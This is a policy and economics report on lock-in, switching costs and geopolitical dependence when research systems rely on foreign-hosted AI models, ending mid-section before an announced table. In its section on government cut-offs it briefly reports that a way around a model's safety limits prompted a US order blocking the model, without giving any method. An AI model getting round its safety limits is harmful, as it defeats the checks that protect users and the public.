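# Dependence and lock-in when national research systems adopt foreign-hosted AI models

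## What a research system depends on when it uses a hosted model

Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, scientists have started using general-purpose AI models to read papers, write code, draft manuscripts and analyse data. Nearly all of the best-known models are hosted, meaning that users reach them over the internet while the company that sells access (the provider) keeps them on servers it owns or rents. The leading providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. In most other countries, a growing part of the research system (universities, public laboratories, research funders and shared scientific computing) therefore relies every day on a foreign company that answers to a foreign government.

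The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers. Anyone with suitable computers can then download a copy and run it without the developer's help. The strongest models are mostly hosted, however, and a research system that prefers them accepts some risk that the service will change, become more expensive or stop.

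### How much scientists use AI

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom and found that nearly half use AI every day. The scientists reported saving an average of just under seven hours a week. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, gives the full breakdown: 46.6% use AI tools intensively, 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes and 7.2% rarely or never. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output.

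These figures probably run high. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which tend to attract frequent users, and most of the researchers work for Google, which sells the Gemini models. A larger survey found lower use. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (190researchblog) reports that, of 6,215 researchers broadly representative of the two organisations that employ them, 25.9% use AI at least daily and 22.2% never use it for work. Worldwide, 58% of researchers in a 2025 survey by the publisher Elsevier had used AI tools for work at some point, up from 37% a year earlier (Evans, 2026, *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*).

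The closest figures for India and African countries cover either employees of all kinds or scientists some years ago. *India leads global workplace AI adoption with 41 pc daily users* (Lokmat Times, 2026) reports an ADP Research survey in which 41% of employees in India and 39% in Nigeria said they use AI nearly every day. Whitehead's *71% of African Workers Use AI on the Job* (2026) describes a PwC survey of five African countries in which far fewer workers, 37%, said that AI helps with hard tasks. Neither survey is much of a guide to AI use in laboratories. Kawale's *Algo Rhythm* reports an earlier Elsevier poll of people in research and health care, in which 22% in India used AI in their work, against 39% in China and 30% in the United States. *The Use and Perceptions of AI Chatbots in Medical Research*, a study of 434 medical researchers in Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Tunis and England, found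 that 40.3% used chatbots in 2023–24, with no statistically significant difference between countries. The Elsevier and chatbot figures are probably well below today's level, given how fast Elsevier's worldwide figure rose in a single year.

Even large surveys cover African scientists thinly. Springer Nature's *AI for content discovery and submission decisions* (2025), based on 3,825 responses, reports India separately but groups Ethiopia's 118 responses under "Other". The broadest African study, summarised in African Business' *AI in Africa's universities* (2026), gathered views from nearly 3,900 people at 47 institutions, but it mixed students, administrators and policymakers with faculty.

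Providers know far more than ministries about how scientists use hosted models. Google drew on 15 million Gemini interactions for the study by Codreanu and colleagues. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) is based on 207,000 research sessions, and Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. To learn how its own scientists use these models, a ministry would have to ask the companies or run a survey, and this puts it at a disadvantage in negotiations.

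Use is also concentrated in a few products. The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* describes a survey by the publisher Wiley in which 81% of the researchers who used AI used ChatGPT. Bulk purchases add to this concentration. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that the California State University system would give ChatGPT Edu, the company's version for education, to some 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, and that Estonia would bring it to 10th and 11th grade pupils nationwide. California bought from a domestic supplier, but Estonia's future scientists will arrive at university already used to one foreign company's product.

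### The path of one request

When a plant scientist at a public university in Pune, India, asks a hosted model to find the error in a script for analysing crop trials, the answer returns within seconds, but the request passes through systems run by several organisations.

A scientist's access to a hosted model depends first on the university. Under the university's contract, the provider opens accounts for staff, who sign in with their university passwords. The university can close an account, leave out a department or let the contract lapse, and the provider can propose new terms at renewal. Where no contract exists, scientists sign up on their own, with a free account or a personal credit card, and the university has no control over their access. In Elsevier's survey, only 32% of researchers rated their institution's governance of AI as good, according to Evans, so such informal arrangements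 are probably common.

A program on the laptop then has to send the script. This may be the provider's own chat page, another company's coding assistant, or a few lines of code that the scientist wrote to call the provider's API (application programming interface, the set of commands through which one program calls another). The maker of a coding assistant can change the model behind it overnight, and users may notice only that the answers have become better or worse. A scientist who calls the API directly chooses the model, as long as the provider still offers it.

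The model reads the script and writes a reply at the provider's end, where the provider has the most control. The provider writes the standing instructions that the model receives with each question, sets limits on use, runs filters that block some requests in sensitive fields such as biology, and replaces or retires versions of the model. It can also suspend the account. The university has no copy of the weights, so it cannot run the model once access ends. The developer of an open-weight model can stop publishing new versions, but it cannot recall a copy that a laboratory has already downloaded.

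The model runs in a data centre that its provider may not own. Google uses its own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from cloud companies. A cloud company can end its contract with a provider, and a fault in its data centre can interrupt the service for every customer at once. Many universities also buy access to models through the cloud company that already stores their data, so a dispute over one service can affect the other.

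Cloud services depend on advanced AI chips. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that American firms design most of these chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. A break in that supply would not stop the request from Pune, because installed chips keep working for years, but it would later lead to rationing or higher prices. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the supply chain down to minerals and energy and concludes that almost no country could own all of it. The researchers' two institutes, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, take donations from Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have an interest in that conclusion. Still, the paper's own ranking supports it fairly well, placing the United States among the leaders in every layer except physical inputs, and the European Union among the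 leaders in every layer except computing hardware.

Finally, the provider must obey the law where it is based. In June 2026 the US government blocked access to Anthropic's model Fable. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held that month, reports that the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington held a "kill switch". Unlike the dependencies above, an order of this kind from a single government could affect several providers at once, and no university contract would protect against it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid order can also require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data are stored. India's government can block a foreign service or restrict what data may leave the country, but it has no say in which models the provider retires or what Washington orders.

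### What a local data centre changes

Governments that worry about this exposure often ask for servers in their own country. If the provider answers Indian requests from a data centre in Mumbai, the crop data stay in India, Indian courts have jurisdiction over the machines, and projects whose data may not legally leave the country, such as studies of patient records, become easier to approve. But the provider still holds the weights and controls which version runs, what the filters block and which accounts stay open, and it could end the Mumbai service from its head office.

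Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation from data sovereignty, two ideas that public debate tends to merge. Data localisation is a legal requirement to store data within the country, and it does not prevent foreign companies from accessing or managing them. Data sovereignty is full legal and physical control over the data and the technology that stores and processes them. Meeting a localisation rule does not change a country's reliance on foreign clouds, APIs and ready-made models.

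They also express the point as a small planning model. A country's control over its AI models (M) depends on its spending on models (x), its control of data (D) and its control of computing (C). M, D and C each range from 0 to 1.

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

Here a measures how effectively money turns into capability, and θ measures how strongly data (D) and computing (C) reinforce each other. If a country spends nothing on models, the first part of the sum is zero and M equals θDC. With θ at 0.3 and both D and C at 0.9, M is then about 0.24, and it falls to zero if either D or C does. A foreign-owned data centre arguably adds little even to C, since the cloud infrastructure counted in C is sovereign. The equation is an assumption about how these factors combine, and the value of θ here is only illustrative.

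*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), surveys products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud arm and OpenAI sell under the label of sovereignty. These products give customers more control over computing, data and where a model runs, but they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the seller. Smaller firms around the world also mostly build their sovereign products on foreign technology. Some arrangements go further than a local data centre and install the model on machines that the customer runs. The model might then keep working for a time after a break with the provider, depending on the licence and on whether the software needs to contact its maker, but it would no longer receive improvements.

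Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, argue that banning foreign clouds can hurt innovation and trade, above all in small economies. They add that a model built at home can become dependent on foreign suppliers again through later updates and links to outside services. Who owns a model at launch is therefore a poor guide to who will control it five years later.

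### Dependence, switching cost and lock-in

Dependence on a service is how much a user would lose if the service were withdrawn, given the best substitute available. Heavy use alone therefore does not make a laboratory dependent. A laboratory that sends thousands of requests a day would lose almost nothing if a rival model did the job equally well. It could depend more on a service it used once a week for a question no other model could answer.

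Switching cost is the one-off cost of moving from one provider to another, in money, labour, time and lost work. Suppose a laboratory uses a hosted model to sort the abstracts of 50,000 papers into categories for a review. To change models, it must rewrite its instructions, compare the new model's classifications with a sample sorted by hand, and perhaps sort all 50,000 again to keep the categories consistent. The laboratory must pay for the weeks this takes, even if the new model costs less per request.

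Lock-in means staying with a provider despite a better alternative, because switching would take more money and effort than the alternative is worth. Dependence does not require a better alternative, and a laboratory can have either one without the other. For example, an invented mathematics group depends on the strongest model on the market but is not locked in, because it only types in questions and has built nothing around the model. An invented ecology laboratory is locked in because it has built one provider's model into the software that tags its field photographs, but it depends on the model very little, since students could replace the automated tagging with a few afternoons of work.

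| Value in US dollars | Mathematics group | Ecology laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Present service, worth per year after its price | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Best other service, worth per year after its price | 40,000 | 3,000 |
| One-off cost of moving | 500 | 10,000 |
| Loss over three years if the present service ends | 180,500 | 6,000 |

The mathematicians depend heavily on their provider, because the next best model is worth 60,000 dollars a year less to them. They are free to leave, though, and would switch within a day if a better model appeared. The ecologists are locked in, because moving would cost them 10,000 dollars, so they turn down a better offer worth an extra 3,000 dollars over three years. But if their provider vanished, they would stop tagging by machine and lose 6,000 dollars, which is less than the cost of moving.

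The size of a research system's loss depends on who withdraws the service. If one company drops out, the mathematicians turn to its closest rival. If both companies are American and the US government restricts them, the mathematicians may have to use a model worth only, say, 15,000 dollars a year to them, which raises their loss over three years to 255,500 dollars. Scientists who move easily between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can therefore depend little on any one company and still depend heavily on the United States. Switching costs may also rise if every laboratory in a country has to move in the same month, because they would all compete for the same few engineers and the same computers.

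The size of the loss would also depend on the task. According to the Stanford FSI memo, the line between work that "good enough" AI can do and work that needs the most advanced models is critical and often unresolved. In the ChatGPT data that Liao and colleagues analysed, reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Weaker models could probably do much of that work with only a modest loss. A smaller share of requests, such as hard proofs or long programming jobs, may account for most of a research system's dependence, and counts of users or messages do not show how large that share is.

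## What economic theory predicts about switching costs and bargaining

A provider can charge more when it knows that leaving would be costly for its customers, and a government with authority over the provider can threaten to cut those customers off. Economists explain the first kind of power with models of switching costs and hold-up. Economists and political scientists study the second through trade dependence and control over networks. Most of these scholars had banks, printing presses and payment systems in mind, so their conclusions apply to hosted models only where the assumptions fit.

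### Low prices first, higher prices later

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, begin with two identical firms that compete to serve one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs a firm c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. Switching firms between periods costs the customer s. In the first period, neither firm can commit to a second-period price.

The reasoning starts with the second period. The rival would charge as little as its own cost, c₂, but a customer who moved would also pay the switching cost, s. The incumbent, which already has the customer, can therefore charge just under c₂ + s. Both firms foresee this extra profit of s and compete for it in the first period, which pushes the first-period price down to c₁ − s. Suppose serving a researcher costs $200 a year and moving costs $180. The researcher then pays $20 in the first year and $380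 in the second. The total is $400, the same as if moving were free.

In this model lock-in does no harm overall, because the early discount offsets the later premium. That result depends on the same customer receiving the discount and paying the premium. In a research system, a doctoral student may learn on a free account and build software around the AI service, while the university pays the higher price at renewal years later. Firms may also offer smaller discounts, either because they spend their expected profits on advertising instead or because very low prices attract customers who leave when the offer ends.

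Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, concludes that in most models switching costs raise firms' profits and lower social welfare, though he concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets. Few researchers have tried to measure switching costs directly. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate that switching costs for Norwegian bank customers are about 4% of the loan. They also cite a study in which US federal agencies in the 1970s tended to buy mainframe computers from their existing supplier, even after the researcher allowed for other influences on the choice.

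Farrell and Klemperer point out that when customers cannot easily leave, a firm can profit by lowering quality instead of raising its price, and that a contract that fixes only the price does not prevent this. The risk is serious for hosted models because the provider controls both the model version and the usage limits. A university could pay the same fee for three years and receive worse service in the third.

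Many providers publish one price list for new and existing customers, so they must balance earning more from existing customers against attracting new ones. Firms with many existing customers tend to charge higher prices, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect, and smaller rivals can then undercut them. Prices tend to be lower in a fast-growing market because new customers matter more. The theory therefore predicts cheap access to hosted models while the market is young, so today's low prices are weak evidence that access will stay cheap.

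### How much an incumbent can charge

For a ministry negotiating a renewal, the model gives a ceiling on the incumbent's price:

p ≤ r + s/T

An incumbent can charge more than a rival with an equally good model, by up to the one-off switching cost divided by the length of the contract in years. In a hypothetical country with 50,000 researchers, a rival offers such a model for $240 per researcher per year, and switching would cost $180 per researcher. Over a three-year contract, the switching cost comes to $60 a year, so the incumbent can charge up to $300. At that price, the ministry pays $15 million a year instead of $12 million. The extra $9 million over three years equals the cost of moving all 50,000 researchers, so the ministry gains nothing by leaving.

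The calculation leaves out interest and assumes that the rival's price will stay the same for three years. Small changes to the other assumptions shift the ceiling a lot.

| Situation | Highest price per researcher per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $300 | $15.0 million |
| Rival pays $90 of each researcher's moving cost | $270 | $13.5 million |
| Preparation cuts the moving cost to $60 | $260 | $13.0 million |
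| Rival's model is worth $50 a year less to each researcher | $350 | $17.5 million |
| Rival cuts its price to $120 | $180 | $9.0 million |

The ministry can save money by making its software easier to transfer, even if it never moves. If this work cuts the moving cost from $180 to $60, the ceiling falls by $40 a head, or $6 million over the contract, so the ministry could spend up to $6 million on the work and still break even. The actual value of s would have to come from migration records, and any egress fee adds to it.

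The ceiling also depends on how hard rivals compete. Farrell and Klemperer describe a market that new firms can enter freely, in which entrants offer new customers a discount because they expect to earn it back. If a customer's chance of staying in the market for another year, adjusted for interest, is 0.9 and the switching cost is $180, new customers pay $162 below cost and old customers pay $18 above it. Old customers therefore pay only a small premium over cost, even though they pay $180 more than new customers. Two suppliers can keep some profit even on customers they win from each other, but three or more equally good suppliers compete that profit away. A third serious bidder may therefore be worth more to a ministry than a long negotiation with two.

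### Hold-up and outside options

The switching-cost model assumes that both sides keep to their contract. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, asked what happens when one side tries to change the terms after the other has invested. In their example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the remaining $4,000 just covers the cost of the machine. The next-best publisher at that site would pay $3,500.

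Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment to slightly above $3,500 a day. The owner will accept, because nobody else nearby pays more, and loses almost $2,000 a day. Without a second publisher, the owner would accept anything above $2,500 a day, which covers the $1,500 running cost and the $1,000 the press would earn elsewhere. The owner also has power over the publisher, who may have to pay more to print tomorrow's newspaper if the owner claims a breakdown or sudden maintenance costs.

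In *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, Klein (1988) traces hold-up, in which one trading partner exploits the other's dependence, to investments that suit only that partner. Hold-up does not require a monopoly at the start. A university may choose among five providers in an open tender and still face hold-up two years later, after its staff have built databases, tests and teaching material around the winner's tools.

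Klein and colleagues considered two main remedies, common ownership and long-term contracts. A contract may name penalties that a court can enforce, or rely on each side's fear of losing future business. But courts are slow, and a supplier can use the threat of delay even when the contract is clear. They therefore expected buyers to pay for standby facilities and avoid specialised investments that would otherwise be worthwhile. They noted that newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not, partly because books are less urgent. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that uses a model to issue flood warnings has more reason to control its own system than one that uses it to summarise old papers.

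For AI, common ownership would mean a model that the research system controls. Klein and colleagues assume that as investments become more specialised, the cost of contracts rises faster than the cost of ownership. This assumption is doubtful for the most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of training them grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind them.

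The economist Oliver Williamson made a similar case for doing specialised work in-house. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) applies Williamson's theory to AI agents that write software. These agents make it cheaper for an organisation to build its own programs, but the organisation owns only the code and relies on an outside company for the AI that wrote it. A university that replaces a foreign subscription this way may escape one supplier and become dependent on another.

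Hold-up theory identifies what the parties can bargain over, and John Nash's 1950 bargaining model predicts how they will divide it. Each side has an outside option, the best it can get if talks fail. In the standard case of equal bargaining skill, each side gets its outside option plus half of the gain from agreement.

Suppose the incumbent spends $200 a year to serve each researcher in the 50,000-person example, and the ministry's alternative costs $300 a year including the move. Reaching an agreement then saves $100 per researcher. If the two sides split that saving equally, the price is $250 per researcher, or $12.5 million a year in total, which is below the $15 million ceiling. If moving were free, the alternative would cost $240 and the price would be $220. The switching cost of $60 a year therefore raises the price by $30, because the incumbent gets half of the extra saving.

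The $300 ceiling applies when the provider can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is closer to the position of a single laboratory paying list price. A ministry that buys for a whole country can expect a price closer to the Nash price if its threat to leave is credible. But if no rival exists and the service is worth $1,000 a year to each researcher, the same formula gives a price of $600, so dependence raises the price far more than switching costs do in this example.

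### When a government cuts off the service

A company that raises its price wants to keep the customer. It loses money if it raises the price too far, and rivals' prices limit how much it can charge. A government may be willing to lose the sale, and it may want something other than money, such as a vote at the United Nations or a change in policy. A government order that covers every provider also removes the rival offers that protect a customer from a single company.

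The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His immediate concern was the pressure Germany had put on its smaller neighbours before the Second World War. As Eichengreen recounts, Hirschman's "influence effect" described how a dominant state could arrange its trade so that interruptions would hurt its partners. Hirschman also devised an index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of each trading partner, which economists now use mostly to measure competition between firms. If a research system bought half its AI from OpenAI and a quarter each from Anthropic and Google, its index would be 0.375 by company but 1, the highest possible value, by country, because all three companies are American.

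Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, restate the problem in terms of outside options. A country gives in to a demand if compliance costs less than the threatened loss. A state gains power by making refusal more painful, and the most it can demand is the difference that its threat creates. In their model, the loss from a complete cut-off of certain inputs is

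loss = β/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − Ω))

where Ω is the share of spending that goes on those inputs, σ is how easily other inputs can replace them, and β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how output responds to inputs. The formula applies when σ is above 1. With β at 0.9 and Ω at 5%, output falls by about 1% if σ is 5, by 4.5% if σ is 2, and by 37% if σ is 1.1. Clayton and colleagues built the model for whole economies, but the lesson carries over: hosted models can be a small item in a research budget and still matter a great deal if nothing can replace them.

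Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why some states have this power and others, even large ones, do not. Global networks for payments or data tend to grow around a few heavily used hubs, because each new user gains by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). They call the use of this position weaponised interdependence. It differs from the power of a large market and from dependence between two trading partners, because the state can also affect countries that trade mainly with each other.

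To exploit a hub, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run it. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States and its allies could both monitor financial messaging and block access to it. The United States could also monitor the internet, but it had no legal means of cutting other countries off. Hosted models looked more like the internet until June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used existing export-control law against Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski describe that order as the closing of a chokepoint, although the hub in this case is a handful of products and the cloud services behind them.

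The order is a less certain example of coercion. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines its title term as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. According to the reports that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a way around the model's safety limits prompted the order, and Washington does not appear to have asked foreign universities for anything. A January 2025 rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to US AI technology came closer to a bargaining tool. Clayton and colleagues describe it as leverage for winning political and technological concessions. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

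The motive for withdrawing a model matters for predicting the next withdrawal, though it hardly matters to the laboratory that loses the model. A threat intended to win concessions has to be credible, and the United States loses sales and trust if it carries the threat out. An order prompted by a security scare involves no demand that a country could meet to keep its access, so bargaining theory is little help in preventing it.

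### What a fallback is worth

Access to Fable stopped on 12 June 2026 and returned on 1 July, 19 days later. If a similar break cost each of the 50,000 researchers $20 a day, the country would lose $19 million. With a 5% chance of such a break each year, the expected loss is $950,000 a year. A ministry that cares only about the average outcome should pay at most that much each year for a fallback that prevents the whole loss. This comes to $19 per researcher, about 8% of the rival's $240 subscription.

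The time savings that scientists reported to Codreanu and colleagues come to about one hour per calendar day, and an hour of a researcher's time might cost $20, so a loss of $20 a day is easy to reach. That figure assumes researchers lose the whole benefit of AI. If they could turn to another hosted model and lose only a quarter of the benefit, the loss would be $5 a day and the most worth spending on a fallback would fall to $237,500 a year. A fallback that prevents 60% of the original $20 loss justifies spending up to $570,000 a year.

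Longer breaks would raise the figure instead. Suppose the 5% consists of a 4.5% chance of a 19-day break and a 0.5% chance of losing access for a whole year. The year-long break would cost $365 million, and the justified spending would rise to about $2.7 million a year. Most of that comes from an event expected once in 200 years, so the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can estimate well from a single withdrawal.

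Governments have paid far more than such sums to avoid relying on a foreign supplier. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of losing access led Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. But satellite navigation also guides weapons and aircraft, so the comparison probably overstates what research alone would justify.

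A fallback can also lower the price in ordinary negotiations, because it improves the ministry's outside option. It protects the ministry against a government only if it lies beyond that government's reach. A second American provider could help reduce the $3 million yearly premium in the first example but offer no protection in the second.

### What would count against these theories

Falling prices do not by themselves refute the switching-cost model, because the most an incumbent can charge is the rival's price plus the customer's cost of switching. If switching costs $60 and the rival's price halves from $240 to $120, the incumbent can charge $180, and its $60 premium rises from a quarter of the rival's price to half. Better evidence against the model would be that universities renewing a contract pay no more than new customers of the same size for service of the same quality, and that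 this continues after market growth slows. Researchers can check this only where universities disclose their contract prices.

Interchangeable interfaces would weaken the argument by lowering switching costs. If a laboratory can change models by editing one line of code, most of the remaining switching cost is the work of checking that the new model gives acceptable results. If that takes an afternoon, both the premium and the risk of hold-up would be very small. For this reason, Klemperer favours public policy that encourages compatible products, and advises particular attention to markets where firms deliberately choose incompatibility.

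Many scientists may also use several providers already. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish the cost of learning a new product, which a user incurs once, from transaction costs, which recur with every switch. A researcher who has learned both ChatGPT and Claude can switch between them freely, and a buyer may take on a second supplier mainly to strengthen its later bargaining position. The Wiley survey found wide use of ChatGPT, but those users may also use Claude or Gemini. If most do, the theory should predict little lock-in for everyday questions and more for software built around one provider.

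These three developments would limit companies' power, but not the power of a government that can order all the providers to stop. The case against weaponised interdependence depends instead on having good substitutes outside that government's control. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared network. They also report the opposing view of the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected global networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided over time. Clayton and colleagues note that sanctions on Russian oil had less effect because China and India kept buying it.

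Strong Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, could play a similar role for AI, although Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future versions too. If scientists lost little by moving to such a model, the $20 a day in the second example would be far too high, and the case for spending on anything more elaborate would be much weaker.

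## Software and test records of models being retired or changed

Much of the evidence on what it takes to replace a hosted model comes from programmers. When a provider shuts down a model, every program that calls it has to switch to another model, and programmers who share their code on the website GitHub leave a dated record of each change.

### What happens when a provider retires a model

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires its main models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined how programmers responded when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shut models down.

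Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program's code) made between 2024 and September 2026 that mentioned a retired model together with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search returned 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down. Two people independently read a sample of 300 and judged 62% to be real moves away from the retired model. The others included updated lists of models and unrelated edits. Kim adjusted the main estimates to allow for this.

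After the adjustment, an estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, though this does not mean that 82% of the programs broke. Among the real migrations after shutdown, the two readers classed 40% as repairs to working products, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying up. Some of the programs were probably not in use at the time.

In 14 of 180 real migrations, the program had hidden the error from its users, and one program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A laboratory that made the same mistake could add wrong labels to a dataset for weeks, which would be worse than a visible breakdown because someone would have to find the bad labels afterwards.

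Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations. About 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI's. When OpenAI closed its Assistants API, a set of tools for building AI assistants, after a year's notice, 13% of migrations were late. Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. By that estimate, if 89% of projects migrate late after 60 days' notice, about 76% would do so after 120 days.

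The evidence linking notice to late migration is weaker than the number of commits suggests, because it comes from only 13 retirements. The link also just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. One OpenAI preview model had six months' notice, and 97% of the migrations from it were still late. The Assistants API also required programmers to rewrite their code rather than just change a model name, which may have made them plan ahead.

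The amount of work depended heavily on how the software used the model.

| What the software does | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a prompt and uses the reply | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model operate other programs | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Searches a collection of documents for the model | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model, trained further on the user's own data | 62 | 14 | 693 |

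Fine-tuned software needs the most work because the extra training is lost with the old model. However, the figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 cases, and in the hand-checked sample the three heavier kinds of software had medians between 224 and 411 lines. The gap between simple and complex software is therefore better established than the exact numbers.

Lines of code also don't measure the work of checking the new model's answers. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned such a check, so most programmers probably changed models without measuring the effect. A laboratory that intends to publish its results cannot skip this check.

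### Why few projects change provider

Of the 2,236 migrations whose messages named the new model, only 8% switched to a different provider. Another 16% added a second provider and kept the first. Projects that reported a breakdown were no more likely to leave their provider than other projects.

The 8% rate does not prove lock-in. Customers may stay because switching takes a lot of money or effort, because the rival model is hardly better, or both. If a provider's new model is the best replacement for its old one, customers will stay even when switching takes no money or effort.

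Usage data suggest that preference is a large part of why users stay with a provider. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models through one interface. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it took users mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on rivals. Changing provider on OpenRouter takes little more than changing a model's name, so the technical work of switching cannot explain much of this loyalty. Habit, or prompts that users have adjusted to suit one model, may explain some of it.

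Kim's line counts do not measure the work of leaving a provider either. Most projects stayed, so the median of six lines mainly reflects the work of moving to a newer model from the same company. Leaving also takes relatively little extra work when a model is retired, because staying takes work too. The small number of departures is therefore at least as consistent with preference or habit as with difficulty switching. A better test would compare projects that had a much better rival model available with projects that did not.

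Programmers switched models late about as often when their software already sent its requests through a layer designed to work with several models as when it did not. Such software accounted for only 3% of the migrations, and 70% of those came after shutdown. Kim also found 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, and they were late 73% of the time at both the first and later ones. A ministry that pays for a fallback would therefore need to make laboratories practise using it.

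Public code is also an imperfect guide to what laboratories do. Many scientists keep their scripts on private machines, and those who use a chat window leave no code at all. Kim could find only projects whose programmers named the retired model, and GitHub's cap on searches truncated the results for some busy months. A typical laboratory script may be simpler than a commercial product and therefore easier to move to a new model, but a laboratory that has published results from one model has more reason to check its replacement carefully.

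### People who use several models

Demirer and colleagues also used records of firms that buy models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to about 50%. Most of these firms still sent more than 90% of their requests to one model, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI at the time, so a firm with three models could still have only one supplier. Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft and a third also works for Amazon, but employers' interests are less likely to influence usage records than questionnaire answers.

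People who use chat services spread their use more widely. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chat users, the 170 active users used 2.83 services on average, and only 17.6% used just one. The sample was small and more interested in technology than the public. Interviewees in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) used several models partly to match them to different tasks and to check important answers with a second one. One man nevertheless stayed with Gemini for his hobby because it already had information about his love of birds, which he did not want to repeat to another model. A scientist whose chat service holds months of project notes may be reluctant to switch for the same reason.

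Lock-in is therefore probably weak for everyday questions and stronger for software, as the economic models would predict. Routing services, which choose a model for each request, could weaken it further. According to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026), the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy the routing service OpenRouter for more than $8 billion. OpenRouter had 8 million users in May. A router makes it easier to switch models, but a foreign university that uses OpenRouter sends each request through another American company.

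Surveys of managers show much more use of multiple models than usage records do. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites industry surveys in which the share of large companies using three or more families of models rose from 68% to 81% in about a year, while only 11% of teams changed provider. In usage records from Azure, about half of firms used only one model. Some of the gap arises because managers may count a model that one department tried once, and large companies have more departments.

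Vendor-commissioned surveys of IT managers also deserve less weight because the vendor chooses the questions and respondents and can leave unwelcome results unpublished. A seller of routing software benefits if managers seem worried about relying on one supplier, while a cloud company facing a competition inquiry benefits if its customers seem free to leave. Managers may not know what their staff use, and some may describe the policy they would like to have.

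Consultants' surveys raise similar doubts. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) surveyed business leaders for *Contested Ground* and found that firms use several providers at once, which the researchers consider encouraging for competition. Three of the four researchers have advised technology firms on competition cases, including Microsoft on its partnership with OpenAI. The fourth joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the team had collected the data. They disclose all this, and their finding may be right, but it is the finding their clients would want. The 11% figure for changing provider is easier to believe than the 81%, because it is close to the 8% that Kim found by a completely different method.

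### Changes under an unchanged name

A retirement at least has a date, but a provider can also change a model while keeping its name.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested for such changes by running the same experiment in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Each model acted as an investor, reading a description of a new company and deciding whether to invest and how much. The description stayed the same within each comparison, while the founder's name and university varied across 216 combinations. Facchini ran each combination 25 times per model, for a total of 248,400 requests to models from five developers.

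A year after the first round, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and DeepSeek's was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only the fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, remained. Its name included a date, which is supposed to identify a fixed version. The table gives some of the model's results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the typical spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

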